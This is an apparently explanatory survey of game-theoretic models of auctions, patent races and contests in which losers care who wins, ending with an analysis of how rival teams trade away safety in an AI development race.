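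Withdrawing works only if the other bidders know about it and believe it. A cannot enter and bid zero instead, because once in the auction it would want to beat D. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest that a bidder could miss the deadline for a required deposit, or that a sports team could sign another player in the same position before the bidding starts. They had no evidence that teams do this on purpose. In a later survey, they note that a seller can prevent strategic non-participation by keeping the list of bidders secret.

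### Waiting for another buyer to step in

The hope that somebody else will pay can also delay a sale when the seller negotiates with one buyer at a time. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1995), in *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation*, study a seller who meets one randomly chosen buyer in each round. The seller can name a price or wait, and the buyer can accept or refuse the offer. After the last round, the seller can no longer sell.

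Suppose owning the object is worth 10 each to A and B. Each would lose 40 if D bought it and 5 if the other did. Owning it is worth 9 to D, who doesn't mind who else buys it. We find the result by working backwards from the last round.

| Rounds left, including this one | The most A or B will pay | What the seller expects from waiting | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Sells to whoever it meets |
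| 2 | 25 | 9.7 | Sells to A or B, refuses D |
| 3 | 21.7 | 19.9 | Sells to A or B, refuses D |
| 4 or more | 19.4 | 21.1 | Waits |

In the last round, a refusal means that nobody gets the object, so each buyer will pay only its own value. One round earlier, A knows that the seller will sell to whichever buyer it meets next. If A refuses, D and B each have a one-in-three chance of buying. The average loss is 15, so A will pay 25.

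With more rounds left, A has more reason to think that B will meet the seller and buy before D gets a chance. B's purchase would cost A only 5, so A becomes less willing to pay. B reasons the same way about A. With four rounds left, each would pay 19.4, but the seller expects to make 21.1 by waiting until they are more worried. Even with a hundred rounds, the seller sells nothing until the last three.

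D gets the object only if the seller meets it in all three of those rounds. This has a 1 in 27 chance of happening, and it would harm A and B by 80 in total. A firm sale to A or B at the start would have avoided that risk. The delay occurs even though everyone knows all the values and harms throughout, whereas most other explanations of delay in bargaining rely on somebody hiding information.

If money now is worth slightly more than money later, the delay near the deadline remains, but the seller will not wait through a very long negotiation for a price it would receive only at the end. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1995), in *Cyclical Delay in Bargaining with Externalities*, find that delay can also occur without a deadline, with negotiations alternating between long waits and short bursts of activity.

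### Evidence, and how to tell fear from spite

A single bid does not show whether a bidder fears a rival or just dislikes it, but comparing bids across different types of auction may help. *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (Chen and Kempe, 2012) treats spite as a dislike of the rival's profit, which depends on the price the rival pays, whereas the harm that A fears from D is the same whatever price D pays.

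This difference can affect prices. In a second-price auction, a loser can make the winner pay more by raising its own bid, which gives a spiteful bidder an extra reason to bid high. Suppose two bidders each have their own value for the item, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each feels a loss equal to half the other's profit. Chen and Kempe's formulas imply an average price of 0.40 in a first-price auction and 0.50 in a second-price auction. Without spite, both averages would be 0.33. If each bidder instead suffered a fixed harm of 0.1 when the other won, both averages would be 0.43.

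The comparison is less clear with more bidders, because fear can also make prices depend on the type of auction. Jehiel and Moldovanu report that a rising-price auction can raise more money than a sealed-bid one because bidders stay in longer while the rival they fear most is still bidding.

Fear may be easier to detect when the seller sets a minimum price. Suppose two bidders compete in a second-price auction with a minimum of 0.5, and each would suffer a harm of 0.1 if the other won. A bidder with an own value of 0.49 doesn't make a serious bid, but one with an own value of 0.51 bids 0.61, because once it bids, it is bidding to beat its rival. Hardly anyone therefore bids between 0.5 and 0.6. Bidders who simply valued the object more highly would leave no such gap.

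In the laboratory, people seem to free-ride less than the theory might suggest. Kim, Kim and Park ran auctions in which externalities affected two of the bidders. Each of the two would rather have left the bidding to the other when the externalities were harmful, while they needed to make matching choices when the externalities were beneficial. Failures to match were more common than free-riding, from which Kim and colleagues infer that people respond more strongly to a possible harm than to a possible benefit. That makes blocking look more reliable than in the equilibrium where both firms choose at random whether to block. But people may respond strongly to harm because they fear losing money or because they resent the person causing the loss, and how often they free-ride does not show which.

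Outside the laboratory, the harm a winner does to the losers is sometimes easier to measure than its effect on bids. Jehiel and Moldovanu quote an estimate from the trade newspaper *Variety* that the American network CBS's broadcast of the 1994 Winter Olympics cost Fox $3 million in advertising revenue, ABC $8–10 million and NBC $12–14 million. These losses are commercial and don't depend on spite. They show that one winner can hurt some losers much more than others, but not that any network had bid more to avoid them.

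The Perrier case has the opposite weakness, because BSN's actions show which owner it preferred but not why. BSN may have expected the Agnellis to be more damaging competitors. It may also have resented them after months of fighting them in court and in the press.

European sales of third-generation mobile phone licences are better suited to a test, because the bidders were established operators and newcomers whose profits depended on which other firms got licences. Hoppe and colleagues use these sales to illustrate how free-riding among established firms affects who enters a market. Even in these sales, a high bid can have several explanations. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe a sale of four blocks of radio spectrum, inspired by the German one, in which each firm can buy one or two blocks. Suppose a firm would earn 10 with one block and two competitors, and 25 with two blocks and one competitor.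 The second block is then worth 15 to it, partly for the extra capacity and partly because buying it keeps a third firm out. The firm would pay the same whichever firm it kept out, so its bid would be evidence that it wanted fewer competitors, but not that it feared a particular one.

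## How hard do rivals race when losing to one is worse than losing to another?

The loser of a race cannot recover what it spent, and it is also harmed by its rival's victory. A firm that fears a rival therefore weighs a guaranteed expense against a better chance of winning. How much it spends depends as much on how spending affects that chance as on how much it fears the rival.

### Buying a patent to leave it unused

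Suppose a firm has a market to itself and earns 100, and somebody could patent a substitute for its product. If a newcomer gets the patent, the two firms share the market and earn 35 each. The incumbent would earn nothing extra from the substitute, since it already serves every customer, but it would lose 65 if the newcomer got the patent. The newcomer would gain 35 by winning and has no business to lose if the incumbent wins. The stakes are 65 and 35, so the incumbent can outspend the newcomer, take the patent and never use it. The difference of 30 is the profit that competition between the two firms would destroy.

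Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published this argument in 1982. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares it with one the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1962. Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outsider would, because the invention replaces profits the monopolist already earns. But he assumed that nobody was competing with the monopolist for the invention. If a newcomer could get it instead, the monopolist would risk losing its existing profits, which gives it a reason to spend more.

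Gilbert's chapter in Salop's *Strategy, Predation, and Antitrust Analysis* (1981) considers the case where the incumbent may also have a use for the invention. The incumbent earns 100 if nobody patents the invention and 150 if it holds the patent. If a newcomer gets the patent, each firm earns 70. The incumbent's own value is 50 (150 − 100) and the harm from the newcomer winning is 30 (100 − 70), so its stake is 80, compared with the newcomer's 70.

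Rasmusen (1999), in *Entry*, gives synthetic caviar as a typical story of an unused invention. In 1976 the American company Romanoff said it had developed a synthetic caviar that would sell for a quarter of the old price. Romanoff called the product a "defensive marketing weapon" and said it would not launch it in the United States unless the Soviet Union launched one first. Rasmusen warns that everyone involved had reasons to mislead. A company with no synthetic caviar might have made the same announcement to discourage competitors.

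Preemptive patenting works only if the biggest spender is almost certain to win and the patent blocks every other way into the market. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) add that a monopolist may not know about all the technologies that could compete with its own. Gilbert himself concluded in 1981 that preemptive patenting would be rare, because patents give little monopoly power in most industries.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the incumbent also loses its advantage if the winner can sell the patent. Suppose that in the first example the newcomer wins and sells the patent to the incumbent for 50. The incumbent keeps its monopoly but pays half of its profit to the newcomer, so both firms end up with 50. If the incumbent wins instead, it has 100 and the newcomer has nothing. Each firm's stake is therefore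 50. The two stakes are also equal at any other price, so the firm that is better at research wins. The incumbent no longer has an extra reason to race, because it can pay to avoid most of the harm afterwards. This works only if the rival is willing to sell and the government allows the sale.

### When nobody may win for a long time

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spent the most would get the patent, and concluded that the incumbent would outspend the newcomer. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, defends the opposite conclusion, which she first reached in 1983. If discovery is uncertain, the incumbent spends less than the newcomer and loses more often than it wins.

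In her model, a firm's spending determines its rate of discovery, its chance of success in the next short period if nobody has succeeded yet. At a rate of 0.1 a year, a firm has about a 39 per cent chance of success within five years. Past spending makes no difference, so a firm that has searched for ten years is no closer to success than one that started today.

Arrow called an innovation drastic if the old product can no longer compete with it. In a race for such an innovation, the winner might earn 150 and the loser nothing, while the incumbent earns 100 until somebody succeeds. Winning is then worth 150 to the newcomer, which earns nothing otherwise. It is also worth 150 to the incumbent if the newcomer would otherwise win, but only 50 if nobody would. An incumbent that considers these two cases equally likely gains 100 on average from winning, which is less than the newcomer gains.

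The incumbent can be more patient than the newcomer because it earns monopoly profits for as long as the search lasts, while the newcomer earns nothing until it succeeds.

The result is less clear if the old product can still compete. In the example from Gilbert's 1981 chapter, winning is worth 80 to the incumbent if the newcomer would otherwise succeed and 50 if nobody would. The incumbent's expected gain from winning exceeds the newcomer's 70 only if the incumbent thinks the newcomer has more than a two-thirds chance of succeeding. This calculation simplifies a race that takes place over time, but Gilbert reaches a similar conclusion about the full model, saying it is easy to find plausible cases in which the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as the newcomer. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) also describes preemption as strongest when the innovation is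 not drastic.

Uncertainty alone does not make the incumbent spend less. In Rasmusen's model, chance decides who wins, but somebody always gets the patent, and the incumbent spends at least as much as the newcomer. It spends more, and leaves the patent unused, if the new product would earn less than the old one after launch costs. In Reinganum's model, the incumbent spends less because its own success could end current profits that might otherwise have continued.

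That reason disappears if other firms would make up for any research the incumbent didn't do. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, assumes that anyone can join the race and that the incumbent can commit to a level of research in advance. Outsiders keep joining until one more would expect to lose money. If the incumbent does less research, more outsiders join, so its present profits will end at about the same time whatever it does. It can affect only who ends them, and it invests more than any outsider.

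### When would a leader rest?

Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, distinguish two incentives for a firm to develop an invention. The stand-alone incentive is what the firm would gain from developing it if no rival could. The preemption incentive, which equals the firm's stake, is what it would gain from developing it if a rival would otherwise do so. In Gilbert's 1981 example, the incumbent's stand-alone incentive is 50 and its preemption incentive is 80. Both are 70 for the newcomer, because it is not harmed when the incumbent wins.

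The difference affects when the incumbent acts. Suppose the invention would cost 100 to develop today and the cost falls by 5 every year. The profits in the example are totals, and we ignore interest. If no rival could win, the incumbent would wait at least ten years, until the cost fell to 50. But the newcomer could develop the invention at a profit once the cost fell below 70, in about six years. The incumbent therefore acts just before then and ends up with 150 − 70 = 80, compared with 70 if it let the newcomer win.

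The incumbent wants to win only if the harm from losing is large enough, but when it acts depends on the newcomer. If the harm were 60 instead of 30, the incumbent would still wait until the newcomer was about to act, because acting earlier would only cost more. This assumes the incumbent knows what the newcomer can do and when. If it had to guess, a greater fear of losing would give it reason to act earlier.

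A rival's success can also be good for the loser. Suppose the incumbent could copy or license the newcomer's invention and earn 120, which is 20 more than if nobody had invented anything. Its preemption incentive would be only 30, less than its stand-alone incentive, so it would prefer the newcomer to pay for the research. Katz and Shapiro find that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if those are hard to imitate.

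A leader can also slow down if it is so far ahead that no rival can catch up. Suppose that research adds up over time and the first firm to reach a known total makes the discovery. Gilbert explains that a leader with a large enough lead can then guarantee success. The laggard drops out, and the leader continues as if it had no rivals. Its pace depends only on its stand-alone incentive, even though its preemption incentive may be very large.

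*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) finds that a laggard with no hope of taking the lead drops out, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. It drops out because the leader can respond to anything it does.

Such a leader is safe only if it can see what the laggard is doing and discovery is predictable. Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which discovery is uncertain but past research improves a firm's chances. The leader may then reduce its effort and rely on what it has already learned, while the laggard works harder to catch up. In some versions, though, a firm responds to a rival's progress by spending more.

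### How much effort does fear add between two rivals?

In a lottery contest, where each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, we can calculate how hard each side will race. Corchón's *The theory of contests* lists buying weapons and hiring lawyers among the actions such models can describe.

Suppose A spends x and D spends y. A has an own value of v and suffers a harm of a if D wins. Its expected result is the chance of winning times v, minus the chance of losing times a, minus its effort:

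v·x/(x + y) − a·y/(x + y) − x

Writing S for A's stake, v + a, turns this into

−a + S·x/(x + y) − x

The −a at the beginning is the same whatever A does, so only the stake affects how hard A races.

A should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected gain by exactly one unit. For A, this happens when S·y/(x + y)² = 1. If D's stake is R, the condition for D is R·x/(x + y)² = 1. Together these imply that x/y = S/R, so the two efforts are in the same proportion as the stakes. Substituting this into A's condition gives

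x = S²R/(S + R)²

If A's stake is S and D's stake is R, A's effort is S²R/(S + R)² and D's effort is SR²/(S + R)².

Suppose the prize is worth 10 in itself to each side. If neither fears the other, each side's stake is 10. If A would lose 30 when D won, A's stake rises to 40. The final row shows what happens when D fears A equally.

| Stakes of A and D | A's effort | D's effort | A's chance of winning | A's expected result | D's expected result |
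|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 40 and 10 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 80% | −4.4 | +0.4 |
| 40 and 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% | −20 | −20 |

When only A is afraid, A puts in more effort and D puts in less, because each unit of effort gains D less against a determined opponent. Total effort rises from 5 to 8. When both are afraid, total effort rises to 20, four times the level without fear, but the odds are the same as when neither is afraid. Each then expects to lose 20, compared with 10 if they had tossed a coin for the prize.

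Both would be better off if each halved its effort to 5, since the odds would not change. But if D puts in 5, A does best by putting in about 9.1, which raises its chance of winning to 65 per cent. D has the same incentive. An agreement to slow down therefore needs some way to detect or punish cheating, even when both sides would benefit from it.

A contestant doesn't always race harder when its rival fears losing more. If A's stake is 40, its effort is greatest when D's stake is also 40. If D's stake were 160, A would spend 6.4, the same as when D's stake was 10. A would still care as much about the result, but would have only a 20 per cent chance of winning.

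### When a small lead decides the race

In an all-pay auction, where the biggest spender is certain to win, neither side can settle on a fixed effort, so each has to be unpredictable. If both stakes are 40 and A always spends 20, D can win by spending slightly more. If A always spends 40, D will give up, and A could have won by spending almost nothing.

In equilibrium, each side chooses an effort at random, with every amount between 0 and 40 equally likely. If A chooses 12, it has a 12/40 chance of winning, so its expected gain is 40 × 12/40 = 12, the same as its effort. The two are equal for any other amount up to 40, so A is willing to choose at random. Each side's effort averages 20, twice as much as in the lottery contest. This cancels its expected gain from winning, so each side ends up as badly off on average as if it had made no effort and its rival had won.

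With stakes of 10 and 10, each spends 5 on average, and mutual fear again multiplies this by four, to 20. With stakes of 40 and 10, A spends 5 on average and D only 1.25. D spends nothing three-quarters of the time, because A would find it worthwhile to beat any effort that is worthwhile for D. A wins 87.5 per cent of the time. Average total spending is 6.25 when only A fears its rival, compared with 10 when neither does.

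### What does a third contestant change?

When a contest has three or more contestants, the value of extra effort to each one depends on which rival's chance of winning it reduces. Linster's *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior* (1993) allows for this by giving each contestant in a lottery contest a separate value for every possible winner.

When A increases its effort, it reduces every rival's chance in proportion to how large that chance was. A's incentive is therefore an average of its stakes against all its rivals, weighted by their chances of winning. In equilibrium, this average must equal the total effort X for every contestant that takes part:

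X = Σ pⱼ·rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is contestant i's stake against rival j, pⱼ is the rival's chance of winning, and the sum covers all of i's rivals.

Suppose A, B and D each have an own value of 10, and each would lose 10 if either of the others won. All the stakes are then 20, and each contestant spends about 4.4 and wins a third of the time. Now suppose A and D fear each other more, so that each would lose 20 if the other won. Their stakes against each other rise to 30, but their stakes against B, and B's against them, stay at 20.

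A and D now each spend 6.4 and win 40 per cent of the time. B spends only 3.2 and wins 20 per cent of the time, although it wants the prize as much as before and the others fear it no more than before. Yet B's victory would do the least damage. Not counting what they spend on the race, the three contestants would be 10 worse off in total if B won and 20 worse off if A or D won.

Klose and Kovenock call contestants like A and D radicals and those like B centrists, based only on their stakes and not their politics. A radical belongs to every pair of contestants whose stake against each other is the highest.

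The pattern is different when A and B have a common enemy, D. Suppose A and B would each lose 30 if D won, D would lose 30 if either of them won, and A and B would each lose 10 if the other won. The stakes are 40 between D and each of the others, and 20 between A and B. In a lottery contest, D spends 9.8 and wins 43 per cent of the time, while A and B spend 6.5 each.

If A and B feared each other as much as they feared D, each of the three would win a third of the time. A and B are therefore less likely to stop D when they get on better, because each relies more on the other to do it, as in the auctions where two bidders feared the same rival. If A and B didn't mind which of them won, they would spend 10 between them, the same as a single contestant with a stake of 40, and D would win half the time.

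### Why moderates can stop competing

Centrists do much worse in an all-pay auction than in a lottery contest. If A, B and D have the stakes from the example with two radicals, A and D each choose an effort at random between 0 and 30, while B, the centrist, spends nothing and never wins. Total effort averages 30, compared with 16 in the lottery contest.

B stays out because it would have to outspend A and D at the same time. If B spent 15, it would beat each of them half the time but both of them only a quarter of the time. B would be paying 15 for a chance worth 5, a quarter of its stake of 20. Spending 30 would guarantee victory but cost more than winning is worth. In a lottery contest, even a small effort gives B some chance of winning, and rivals with much larger budgets cannot reduce that chance to zero.

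A radical does better by competing than by leaving the race to B. If A stayed out, B and D would each spend at most 20, B's stake, and D would sometimes win. A could instead spend 20 and win for certain, which would leave it as well off as if B were certain to win, and so better off than if it stayed out and risked a victory for D.

Klose and Kovenock prove that this is the only equilibrium with two radicals and one centrist. It remains an equilibrium however many centrists are added. None of them spends anything, because each would still have to beat both radicals on its own.

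Klose and Kovenock note that B could still win an ordinary auction with a bid of 20 if everyone expected it to. That expectation could not last in a race, because if A and D were sure to stay out, B would have no reason to spend 20. Once B spent less, A or D would return.

Some of Klose and Kovenock's assumptions favour the radicals. They suppose that any two contestants fear each other equally, and that everyone must spend the same to make the same progress. A centrist that could make progress cheaply enough might take part, and a strict enough limit on a radical's spending could also improve the centrist's chances. Groups do not necessarily help, because if each member decides separately how much to contribute, there is an equilibrium in which only the keenest member spends anything.

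### Identical contestants with different results

The all-pay auction with a common enemy has more than one equilibrium. In one, A stays out while B and D each choose an effort between 0 and 40. Each averages 20 and wins half the time. B's expected result is −30, the same as if D had won unopposed. A's is −20, because it makes no effort and loses only 10 when B wins. A and B have the same stakes, but B ends up 10 worse off because it races. In another equilibrium, A and B swap roles.

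In another equilibrium, A and B behave alike. Each stays out about 40 per cent of the time and spends 8.7 on average, while D spends 13.7. All three have an expected result of about −23.7. With these figures, Klose and Kovenock's formulas imply that D still wins half the time, but total effort falls from 40 to about 31.

Without identity-dependent externalities, the different equilibria of an all-pay auction would not produce this inequality. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1995), in *The All-pay Auction with Complete Information*, found that three identical contestants can race in many different ways, but each has an expected payoff of zero in every equilibrium, whether it races or sits out. Once A cares whether B or D wins, the value of staying out depends on how hard B is racing.

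*The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information and Identity-Dependent Externalities* (Klose and Kovenock, 2014) shows that if two contestants race while the others stay out, the same two usually remain the only racers after a small harm from losing to a particular rival is added. Suppose winning is worth 40 to A, 30 to D and 10 to B. If none of them fears another, A and D bid up to 30, A wins 62.5 per cent of the time, and B stays out.

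Suppose B would lose 50 if D won. B's stake against D is then 60, higher than either racer's stake, but B still stays out. It would have to spend 30 to be certain of stopping D. In return it would gain the prize, worth 10 to it, and avoid a 37.5 per cent chance of losing 50, which is worth 18.75. The total is 28.75, slightly less than B would spend. Smaller efforts are even worse value because they rarely beat both rivals. B would enter only if the harm were above about 53. Below that, A's effort to win the prize protects B well enough that B does better by staying out, even though A doesn't care about B.

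### How do people race in the laboratory?

People may not choose their efforts at random as the theory requires. Klose tested this in *All-pay auctions with identity-dependent externalities*, using groups of three who knew one another's values. Theory predicted that an all-pay auction and an ordinary one would raise the same amount of money in her experiments, but they raised different amounts when the externalities were negative.

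In the all-pay auctions, average bids were close to the prediction when a rival's victory benefited the losers and significantly higher than predicted when it harmed them. But bids were also higher than predicted when it did neither, so fear of a rival cannot be the only explanation. Even experienced players tended to bid very low or very high and avoid the middle. Klose finds that loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, explains the pattern well. Loss-averse players dislike middling bids because they cost a good deal and often lose.

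## How does dislike of a rival's victory erode safety in an AI race?

In the contests discussed so far, a contestant had to spend more of its own money or effort to go faster. A team building advanced AI can also go faster by skipping precautions, and if its system then causes a disaster, its rivals suffer too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety such teams would give up to win. The journal *AI & Society* published their model in 2016, and later work on AI races builds on it.

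### The rules of the race

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. After that, only the winner's system matters. It works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose A has a capability of 0.7 and D has 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.4 and D chooses 0.3, A wins by 0.3 to 0.2, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. D could win by cutting its safety level to 0.1, but the chance of disaster would then be 90 per cent.

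A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if its enmity is 0, but considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

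If the safety level would be s whichever team won, winning is worth s on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the stake is e × s. In the patent and lottery contests the stake was fixed, but here it shrinks as the teams become less careful, because there is less to gain from winning when the race is more likely to end in disaster.

Enmity need not involve ill will. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) gives the loser of a safe race the same kind of payoff, but describes the loss as the size of the winner's advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, name two sources of enmity between states. The states may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing it to anyone would be dangerous. Even bitter rivals would have little enmity in a race for a slightly better tank. As in other two-sided contests,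 a team with an enmity of 0.5 behaves the same way whether it wants the profits for itself or dreads what its rival would do with the system.

A team gives up safety only if it wins, much as a bidder in a first-price auction pays only if it wins. Two teams that know each other's capability can therefore settle on fixed choices, which contestants in an all-pay auction cannot do. But the loser of this race is affected by the winner's safety level, while the loser of an auction has no reason to care how much the winner paid.

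### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an upper limit, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so skipping precautions helps a team little. The teams take no precautions when μ is close to zero, because the race then depends almost entirely on how much risk each team takes.

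Suppose first that there are two teams, that μ is 1 and that neither team knows any capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level s. If one of them cuts its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε, and each extra win is worth e × s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/2 on average. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

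e × s = 1/2, so s = 1/(2e)

When enmity is 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. When enmity is 0.5, both choose full safety. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it loses more by adding risk than a weak team does. If safety rises in proportion to capability, so that s = kx, the teams' scores lie closer together than their capabilities, and a cut of ε lets a team overtake rivals across a band of width ε/(1 − k). The gain is e × kx × ε/(1 − k). The cost is ε times the team's existing chance of winning, which is x. The two are equal when ek = 1 − k, which gives

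s = x/(1 + e)

At an enmity of 1, a team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third and the risk is 67 per cent.

In the remaining case, both teams know both capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning then gives the laggard almost s − Δ, and losing gives it (1 − e)s. It prefers to win if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or e × s > Δ. The leader therefore keeps its safety level just low enough to make a challenge not worthwhile:

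s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller

The laggard sets its safety level at s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level and Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. At that point, the leader would lose if it became any more careful. The two teams' capabilities are one-third apart on average, so at an enmity of 1 the risk is again 67 per cent.

| Teams, μ and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
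|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and in most cases makes it more dangerous. Teams are most careful when they know nothing about where they stand, because a team that might be far ahead or far behind has little reason to think a small cut in safety will decide the race.

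Whether it is safer for the teams to know each other's capabilities depends on enmity and μ. When each team knows only its own capability, a careless winner emerges only if both teams are weak. When each team also knows the other's, a careless winner emerges whenever the two are close. Both teams fall in the bottom fifth of the range only 4 per cent of the time, but they are within a fifth of the range of each other 36 per cent of the time, so public knowledge is more dangerous in the third row of the table. At low enmity, though, a team that knows it has a modest lead can be fully safe.

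Adding teams usually raises the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues find an exception. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, extra teams make it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking chances. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. A later model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the more usual result. In it, once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though each expects success to leave it worse off.

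In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because research groups knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now know far more. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can see what a firm has deployed but not what it has built internally. On that assumption, today's race falls between the second and third columns.

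The apparent benefits of ignorance also depend on each team choosing its safety level only once. Teams that adjust their speed over time may need to see each other's progress to hold back together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes such a model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

### Whose enmity matters?

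Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. They mention letting it differ between teams only as a possible refinement and don't work out the results, but their rules are enough to derive them.

When both teams know both capabilities, the laggard's calculation limits how safe the leader can be. The e in Δ/e is therefore the laggard's enmity, and the leader's own enmity has no effect. With a lead of 0.2 and a laggard whose enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. With the same lead and a laggard whose enmity is 0.2, the leader can be fully safe, even if its own enmity is 0.8.

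A leader that is indifferent to who wins still races because it can always win more safely than the laggard. If the laggard is about to win at a safety level of 0.5, the leader can win instead at just under 0.7. Both a leader that cares only about avoiding disaster and one that hates its rival would make that choice.

Halving the laggard's enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. If the laggard came to believe it had less to fear from the leader's success, and its enmity fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. A laggard with an enmity of 1 gives up all safety, and the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, the size of its lead. Enmity above 1 would make no further difference, because the laggard would have no precautions left to cut.

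A team's own enmity matters more when neither team knows any capability. Suppose μ is 1, A has an enmity of 1 and D has an enmity of 0.5. A chooses a safety level of about 0.68 and D about 0.78, and the risk of disaster is 28 per cent. The risk would be 50 per cent if both teams had an enmity of 1, and zero if both had 0.5. The team with more enmity is now the less careful one, because neither team knows who is ahead and each has to weigh the chance that cutting its own safety level will decide the race.

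### Would the leader do better to let the rival win?

In the earlier example, the leader has a lead of 0.2 and the laggard has an enmity of 0.8. The leader wins at a safety level of 0.25, so its expected result is 0.25. The laggard values a safe win by the leader at only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so its expected result is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

Suppose the leader could bind itself to full safety whatever the laggard did. The laggard would then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. The risk of disaster would fall from 75 to about 20 per cent, and the laggard's expected result would rise from 0.05 to 0.8. The leader would get 0.8 × (1 − e), where e is now its own enmity. This is better than 0.25 as long as

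1 − e > 0.25/0.8, or e < 0.69 approximately

A leader with an enmity of 0.5 would get 0.4 by giving way and 0.25 by racing. A leader with an enmity of 0.8 would get only 0.16 by giving way, so it would rather race. The leader's enmity therefore determines whether it would give way, but not how careful it is once it races. The comparison assumes that the leader knows how careful the laggard would be. A leader that expected the laggard to be more reckless would have less reason to give way.

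A smaller lead makes giving way more attractive to the leader, because a close race is more dangerous and the laggard needs to cut less safety to win. The leader would give way if its enmity were below 0.86 with a lead of 0.1, but only if it were below 0.17 with a lead of 0.4. Above a lead of about 0.44, even a leader with no enmity does better by winning.

Without a binding commitment, the leader will not carry out its plan to give way. Suppose it announces full safety and the laggard, believing this, plans a safety level of 0.79. The leader can then win by cutting its level from 1 to 0.98. For a leader with an enmity of 0.5, this raises its expected result from about 0.4 to 0.98. The laggard can win again by cutting to 0.77, and the leader can respond by cutting to 0.96.

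Each of the leader's cuts to safety is reasonable at the time, because it replaces a victory by the laggard with a safer victory by the leader. Even someone who doesn't care who wins would approve. But the cuts continue until the leader's safety is at 0.25 and the laggard's is at 0.05. The laggard stops there because winning at 0.05 is worth no more to it than losing to a leader at 0.25.

If the laggard expects this, it will not believe the original announcement. The leader with an enmity of 0.5 then ends up with 0.25 instead of 0.4, and the laggard with 0.05 instead of 0.8. Both would gain if the leader could make a binding commitment.

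### When luck can decide the race

The team with the highest score always wins in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, so a tiny cut can change the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this for a race between two states. In their version, the chance of winning rises smoothly with the lead in score, at a rate that depends on a number, m, that they call *decisiveness*:

Chance that i wins = exp(m × score of i) / [exp(m × score of i) + exp(m × score of j)]

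A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 73 per cent of the time when m is 5 and 88 per cent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

The equations give the following results when the states know each other's capability, the lead is 0.2, and each side has an enmity of 0.8.

| Decisiveness | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
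|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 59% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 67% | 70% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 78% | 78% |
| No luck | 0.25 | 0.05 | 100% | 75% |

When luck matters a lot, cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning so little that neither state does it, even though their enmity is high. As decisiveness increases and luck matters less, both states cut safety, and the laggard cuts more. The risk is slightly higher at a decisiveness of 20 than with no luck at all, because the careless laggard still wins about one race in five.

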